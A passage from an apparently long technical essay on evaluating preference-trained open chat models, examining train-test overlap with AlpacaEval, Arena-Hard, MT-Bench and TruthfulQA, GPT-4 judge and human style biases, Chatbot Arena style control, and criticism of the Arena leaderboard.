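The two matching rules can disagree. If a training prompt copies a 20-word test prompt but changes the eleventh word, matching runs of ten and nine words remain. The eight-token rule counts 19 of the 20 words as matched, while the 13-word rule matches none. UltraFeedback could therefore still contain near-copies of AlpacaEval prompts. Neither rule would detect a paraphrase that changes every eighth word.

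Short questions are another gap. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, compares four ways of searching a training set for AlpacaEval prompts. In the first set listed, they gave these rates:

| Matching method | Share of AlpacaEval prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.25 |
| Eight-token runs | 0.00 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 46.58 |
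| Similarity of embeddings, with a language model | 13.6 |

The exact search found about two prompts that the eight-token search missed, probably because they were too short to contain a run of eight tokens. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, can reveal paraphrases, but they also match prompts that are merely on similar subjects. *Tulu 3* tried embeddings and chose eight-token runs instead because it could not reliably tell the two apart. The 46.58% is therefore probably far above the true paraphrase rate, and 0.00% is clearly too low.

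No published audit seems to give an overlap rate for UltraFeedback with Arena-Hard or MT-Bench, or for the RLHFlow model's other five prompt sources or Nectar with any of the three chat tests. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) notes a similar gap at Alibaba, which published Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores for Qwen2-72B without overlap figures for either test. Apple did report overlap for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but had not filtered its training data against them.

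### Storm-7B's filter

Storm-7B is a partial test of whether overlap matters. Liu and colleagues removed the Nectar prompts they found to overlap with AlpacaEval, and the model still reached an LC win rate of 50.5%. If they found all the identical prompts, the large gain did not depend on training on exact copies.

They do not describe their matching rule or say how many prompts they removed. A search for shared runs of words would miss most paraphrases and perhaps some very short questions. One question in their appendix, "Why can I see the moon during the day?", has only nine words, so a search for 13-word matches would miss it even if a training prompt copied it exactly.

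The filter also covered only the prompts used to train the chat model, Storm-7B. The reward model, Starling-RM-34B, had already been trained on Nectar. If Nectar contained AlpacaEval prompts, the reward model could have learned how GPT-4 ranked answers to them. It would then have carried some of that information into Storm-7B's training, even though Storm-7B was not trained on those prompts. This effect is less direct than that of training on the evaluation prompts, and nobody has measured it.

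Liu and colleagues filtered their training prompts only for overlap with AlpacaEval, but Storm-7B improved much more on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard. This is some evidence against overlap as the main source of its gains, because overlap would probably have helped more on the unfiltered benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. However, Nectar may have contained few Arena-Hard prompts.

### How much overlap could add

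The raw win rate is an average over 805 prompts, so a few of them can't change it much. If 5% of them, about 40, overlapped with training prompts, turning all of those from certain losses into certain wins would add 5 points. By comparison, the Snorkel model gained 15.5 raw points and Storm-7B gained 37.9. The 5% is hypothetical, since no one has measured the overlap rate for either model's final training set.

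A starting model already wins some comparisons, so the realistic limit is lower. If it wins a share $p$ of the overlapping comparisons and a share $f$ of the test overlaps, the most it can gain is

$$100\,f\,(1-p)$$

percentage points. With the base models' average win rates as $p$, overlap could explain the whole gain only if 18% of prompts became certain wins for the Snorkel model and 43% for Storm-7B. ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M have overlaps of about that size, so such rates are not impossible in an unfiltered dataset. But a 7B model would also have to beat GPT-4 Preview every time on those prompts, after practice without a reference answer in the Snorkel model's case. The small benefit from best-of-16 selection makes that very unlikely.

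The limit does not apply exactly to the length-controlled win rate, because changing 40 verdicts can change the estimated effect of length, and therefore the predictions for all 805 prompts.

Overlap could matter more on the other two tests. On Arena-Hard, a 5% overlap is 25 prompts, again worth up to about 5 points, which is a large share of the roughly 8 points that the Snorkel model and Storm-7B each gained. On MT-Bench, 5% is four questions. Raising the average score on those four from 7.5 to a perfect 10 would add 0.125 to the overall score, more than the Snorkel model's gain of 0.07 but far less than the RLHFlow model's 0.77.

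### TruthfulQA

The overlap is certain for TruthfulQA, because Cui and colleagues put all of its questions into UltraFeedback. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on Tülu 2, also notes that the UltraFeedback data used for Tülu 2's DPO training included TruthfulQA prompts.

TruthfulQA also comes with reference answers, and Cui and colleagues chose it partly because these make it easier for GPT-4 to rate an answer's honesty. UltraFeedback's ratings may therefore contain information from the reference answers. The RLHFlow reward model was trained on comparisons from UltraFeedback, so some of that information could have reached the chat model. Snorkel AI did not use the ratings themselves.

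TruthfulQA scores also affect the Open LLM Leaderboard averages. The table shows how much each average changes with training, with and without TruthfulQA.

| Trained model | TruthfulQA score | Change in average of six tests | Change without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel model | 66.85 → 70.86 | +0.57 | −0.12 |
| The SPPO team's iterative DPO, round 3 | 66.85 → 67.89 | −1.22 | −1.67 |
| SPPO on Mistral, round 3 | 66.85 → 69.97 | +0.66 | +0.17 |
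| SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, round 3 | 51.65 → 58.04 | +1.92 | +1.02 |
| Storm-7B | 52.52 → 57.57 | −0.94 | −2.14 |

With TruthfulQA excluded, the Snorkel model's small gain disappears and Storm-7B's loss more than doubles, but SPPO on Llama still improves by a point. Storm-7B's exposure to TruthfulQA is unknown because Liu and colleagues report no filter for it.

However, overlap may not have raised the TruthfulQA scores. The three Mistral models in the table used the same prompts and reward model, but their gains ranged from 1.0 to 4.0 points, so training on the questions was evidently not enough to produce a large gain.

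Overlap was not necessary for a higher TruthfulQA score in *Tulu 3* either. *Tulu 3* used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA and ShareGPT prompts, and checked its other training data for overlap. DPO still raised the score from 46.8 to 56.1 for the 8B model and from 55.7 to 67.9 for the 70B model. These gains are larger than any in the table, although the models, the rest of the training data and the test format also differed.

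The RLHFlow model's gain is harder to assess. Dong and colleagues give its TruthfulQA score as 60.4 in one table and 62.2 in another, up from 53.4 for the starting model. They drew 60,000 prompts from their larger collection but do not say how many were TruthfulQA questions. Measuring the effect of overlap would require retraining the model without those questions, using a reward model that had not seen them either.

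## Human votes in Chatbot Arena and smaller human comparisons

No Chatbot Arena rating seems to be on record for the Snorkel model, the RLHFlow model, Storm-7B or the SPPO models. The Arena's table of models from 23 October 2024, preserved in an edit to the site's code (*arena-hard-leaderboard-fix* by tianle-li-nexusflow), lists the Snorkel model but none of the others, and it contains no ratings. The leaderboard of 25 June 2025, as copied in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), has no entry from Snorkel AI, or from Salesforce or UCLA, where the RLHFlow and SPPO teams worked. The Snorkel model may have collected some votes in 2024 and later dropped out, or it may never have collected enough for a rating.

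It is therefore unknown whether Arena voters would prefer these models to their starting models. The nearest substitutes are a Gemma model after one round of preference training, a 7B model trained with Storm-7B's reward model, and Meta's Llama 3 family.

### SimPO's result with human voters

In *SimPO* (2024), Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen trained Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's open chat model, with one round of the Snorkel recipe, using ArmoRM as the reward model and a variant of the DPO loss. Because they ran only one round, the result is evidence about preference training on a model's own answers, not about repeated rounds.

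The SimPO loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Bigr)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|y|$ gives an average per token, so a long answer is not at a disadvantage for having more token probabilities to multiply together. The loss uses no reference model. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. With the values the team used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$, the loss falls below 0.69 only when the preferred answer's tokens are on average more than $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$ times as likely as the rejected answer's.

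SimPO training raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% and its Arena-Hard score from 40.8% to 59.1%, with no loss in mathematics. A DPO version trained on the same kind of data reached 67.8% and 58.9%. Meng and colleagues had used only automated metrics during development, and they submitted the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena to test whether those metrics matched users' preferences. The SimPO version ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma, and was the top model under 10 billion parameters on 16 September 2024.

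The ratings show how large the improvement was. In June 2025 the SimPO model had 1,234 points, with a 95% interval of ±5, and plain Gemma had 1,209, with an interval of +3/−2. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 25 points, give or take 6. On the Elo scale, a model with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

so 25 points means that voters would choose the SimPO model in 53.6% of direct contests with plain Gemma. A copy of the leaderboard from 2 April 2025, hosted by Hugging Face, has both ratings about 17 points lower and a gap of 24.

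People preferred the trained model, but by a much smaller margin than in the automated tests. SimPO training multiplied Gemma's odds of winning by 2.5 on AlpacaEval, 2.1 on Arena-Hard, and 1.15 in Chatbot Arena. On a logarithmic scale, the Chatbot Arena gain is about 16% of the AlpacaEval gain.

Some of this shortfall could come from the questions. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 were in English, and many Arena conversations continue beyond one question. But if SimPO had kept its full AlpacaEval gain in English and gained nothing in other languages, it would still have beaten plain Gemma about 67% of the time.

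Careless votes and ties could also shrink the gap, because they pull every result towards 50%. They cannot explain the comparison with GPT-4 Preview, because they cannot move a result from one side of 50% to the other. By LC score, the SimPO model beats GPT-4 Preview 72.4% of the time, but GPT-4 Preview's Arena rating of 1,267 in June 2025 implies that the SimPO model wins only 45% of the time. Either the two tests' prompts favour different models, or the GPT-4 judge gives more weight than people do to something in the SimPO model's answers.

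The mismatch between Arena ratings and LC win rates was present in Gemma-2-9B-it before SimPO training. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model family, lists Arena ratings as of August 2024 of 1,187 for Gemma-2-9B-it and 1,186 for GPT-4-0314. Their LC win rates are 51.1% and 35.3%, respectively.

Gemma is also a favourable case. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same way, the released version's LC win rate rose from 26.0% to 53.7%, but its school mathematics score fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. A lower learning rate gave 44.6% on AlpacaEval and kept the mathematics score at 77.0%. The Arena's October 2024 table includes only the Gemma version, so it doesn't show how people would have rated the Llama model whose mathematics score fell so far.

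### What Arena voters prefer

Human votes help to separate better answers from features that only GPT-4 favors, but voters also have their own preferences. In the 49,865 Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, making the preferred answers 20% longer. In the AlpacaEval verdicts they examined, the answers GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer than the ones it rejected.

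They conclude that people share GPT-4's preference for bold text, lists, exclamation marks and openings such as "Sure", usually in a weaker form, but not its preference for emojis and links. The evidence on links is weak, since they appeared in 1.20% of the answers people preferred and 1.08% of those they rejected, a difference in the same direction as GPT-4's but small enough to be due to chance. People favored exclamation marks more strongly than GPT-4 did. 18.5% of the answers people preferred contained one, compared with 15.8% of those they rejected, a gap nearly twice as wide as in GPT-4's verdicts.

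These counts do not isolate the effect of any one feature, because each vote compares two different models, and a stronger model may write answers that are longer, better formatted and more accurate. Still, a DPO model that learned to write longer answers could gain Arena votes as well as a higher AlpacaEval score, so a higher human rating does not prove that the content is better.

### Style control

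The Arena's operators, then called LMSYS, introduced a correction for this in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes style control, the method that Li and colleagues later adapted for Arena-Hard. In the Arena version, the terms for length, headings, bold text and lists each measure a proportional difference between the answers of models $A$ and $B$:

$$z_k=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

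Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in model $A$'s answer. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 before normalisation, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, one standard deviation of extra length is worth 43 rating points, and one of extra bold text is worth 3. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Much of the apparent reward for formatting therefore arises because formatted answers also tend to be longer. The RLHFlow model's frequent bold text might have added little to its appeal to these voters beyond the effect of its length.

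The correction lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In the announcement's table, Llama-3.1-405B stayed 6th overall and rose from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although the text describes it as rising substantially.

Like AlpacaEval's length control, this regression can remove credit for real quality. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and planned randomised trials to address it.

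### SimPO, Starling and Llama under style control

The table shows the closest available cases in June 2025. Cherry AI omits the models' names, but the provider, licence, training cutoff and number of votes identify each row. Models whose ratings are too close to separate can share a rank.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1,209 | +3/−2 | 107 | 103 |
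| Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO | 1,234 | +5/−5 | 90 | 88 |
| openchat-3.5-0106 | 1,109 | +4/−4 | 152 | 144 |
| Starling-LM-7B-beta | 1,136 | +5/−4 | 138 | 150 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,169 | +2/−2 | 125 | 125 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,193 | +3/−2 | 114 | 133 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,224 | +2/−2 | 98 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1,265 | +2/−2 | 75 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 1,286 | +2/−2 | 55 | 39 |

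The SimPO model ranks 17 places above plain Gemma without style control and 15 places above with style control. Its small advantage with voters does not seem to depend on length or formatting. This is reassuring because ArmoRM, which ranked the model's training answers, very strongly favors bold text.

Starling-LM-7B-beta is the rated model most closely related to Storm-7B. Nexusflow trained it from the same base model, openchat-3.5-0106, with the same reward model, Starling-RM-34B, but used PPO instead of DPO. It scores 27 points higher than openchat, which corresponds to winning 54% of direct contests. With style control, openchat ranks six places higher. The two may be level, since models with neighbouring ranks often differ by less than the margin of error, but most or all of Starling's original lead seems to come from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

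AlpacaEval exaggerates Starling's lead over openchat, much as it does SimPO's. Dong and colleagues list LC win rates of 15.6% for openchat and 25.8% for Starling, so Starling's odds of winning were 1.9 times openchat's, compared with 1.2 times in the Arena. Starling's gain was still clear after length control on AlpacaEval but disappeared after style control on the human votes.

This result shows that training against Starling-RM-34B can raise a model's LC win rate by ten points without a comparable improvement in the substance that people vote for. It does not apply directly to Storm-7B, because a length penalty kept that model's answers close in length to the reference answers. But Storm-7B's LC gain is three times as large, and no human votes are available to test it.

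The Llama models are the only ones in the table with repeated rounds of DPO. Dong and colleagues list rejection sampling, DPO and PPO as the preference training behind Llama 3 Instruct. For Llama 3.1, Meta's technical report describes six rounds of fine-tuning and DPO, with new preference labels from human annotators in each round. Llama 3.1's high ratings show that repeated DPO can be part of training a model that people like, but they provide little evidence about the small open recipes, which took their labels from an automatic reward model and had far less data.

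The Arena also has no rating for a Llama model from just before its preference training, so its ratings cannot separate DPO's contribution from the rest of Meta's work. The closest comparison is between generations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 24 more points than Llama-3-8B-Instruct but ranks eight places below it with style control. At 70B, the newer model stays ahead with style control, but its lead narrows from 23 places to 11. The 405B model instead rises 16 places. The ratings of models with similar post-training thus depend on style to very different degrees.

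### Human comparisons by the developers

Of the three main teams, Dong and colleagues report a human check of their own, which used random prompts and helped them choose which version of the RLHFlow model to release. They do not give the number of prompts or raters, say whether the raters knew which model wrote each answer, or report a win rate. The check therefore does not measure how much the released model improved on its starting model.

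Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human judges for Storm-7B. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 raters, who compared answers of similar length, but the answers came from ordinary chat models given different instructions.

A small blind test would have been enough to check the larger claimed gains. If the Snorkel model's LC gain reflected human preferences, the model should win about 63% of direct comparisons with its base model. About 100 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size at the 95% confidence level. Detecting an advantage as small as the SimPO model's over plain Gemma would take about 1,500 votes, which is too many for an informal test but far fewer than the 8,000 that the average Arena model had received by January 2024.

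Such a test would also show whether the gain holds among ordinary users. The Arena's voters are volunteers, and Willison (2025) describes them in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* as a large community of model enthusiasts.

### Criticism of the Arena since 2025

Developers can train a model specifically for the Arena, as they can for AlpacaEval, and this became a problem in April 2025. Meta had entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released. The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests, added the released version to the site and changed their policies for model providers.

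Later that month, researchers from Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They argued that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model in the Arena and make public only the best one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release. The Arena's operators disputed the conclusions and replied that they publish a score only for the version a company releases. That rule prevents a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the company can still choose which version to release after seeing the scores.

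Chance alone gives such a company a modest advantage. On average, the best-scoring of 27 equally good versions will land about two standard errors above their true rating, which is about 5 points if the interval is ±5 and about 10 if it is ±10. Real differences between the versions could add more, because a company can keep whichever style voters like best. Neither effect obviously explains the SimPO model's 25-point lead, because Meng and colleagues describe submitting one model, chosen by automated metrics, and its rating is based on more than 10,000 votes.

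LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the style features. Arena's *sentiment control*, which is the same post at the site's current address, cautions that a positive tone may go together with better answers, so this adjustment too could remove credit for quality. Arena publishes its text ratings with and without style control, so readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation.

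Developers still rely on these votes. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) presents Arena ratings as its human evaluation of two Gemma models.
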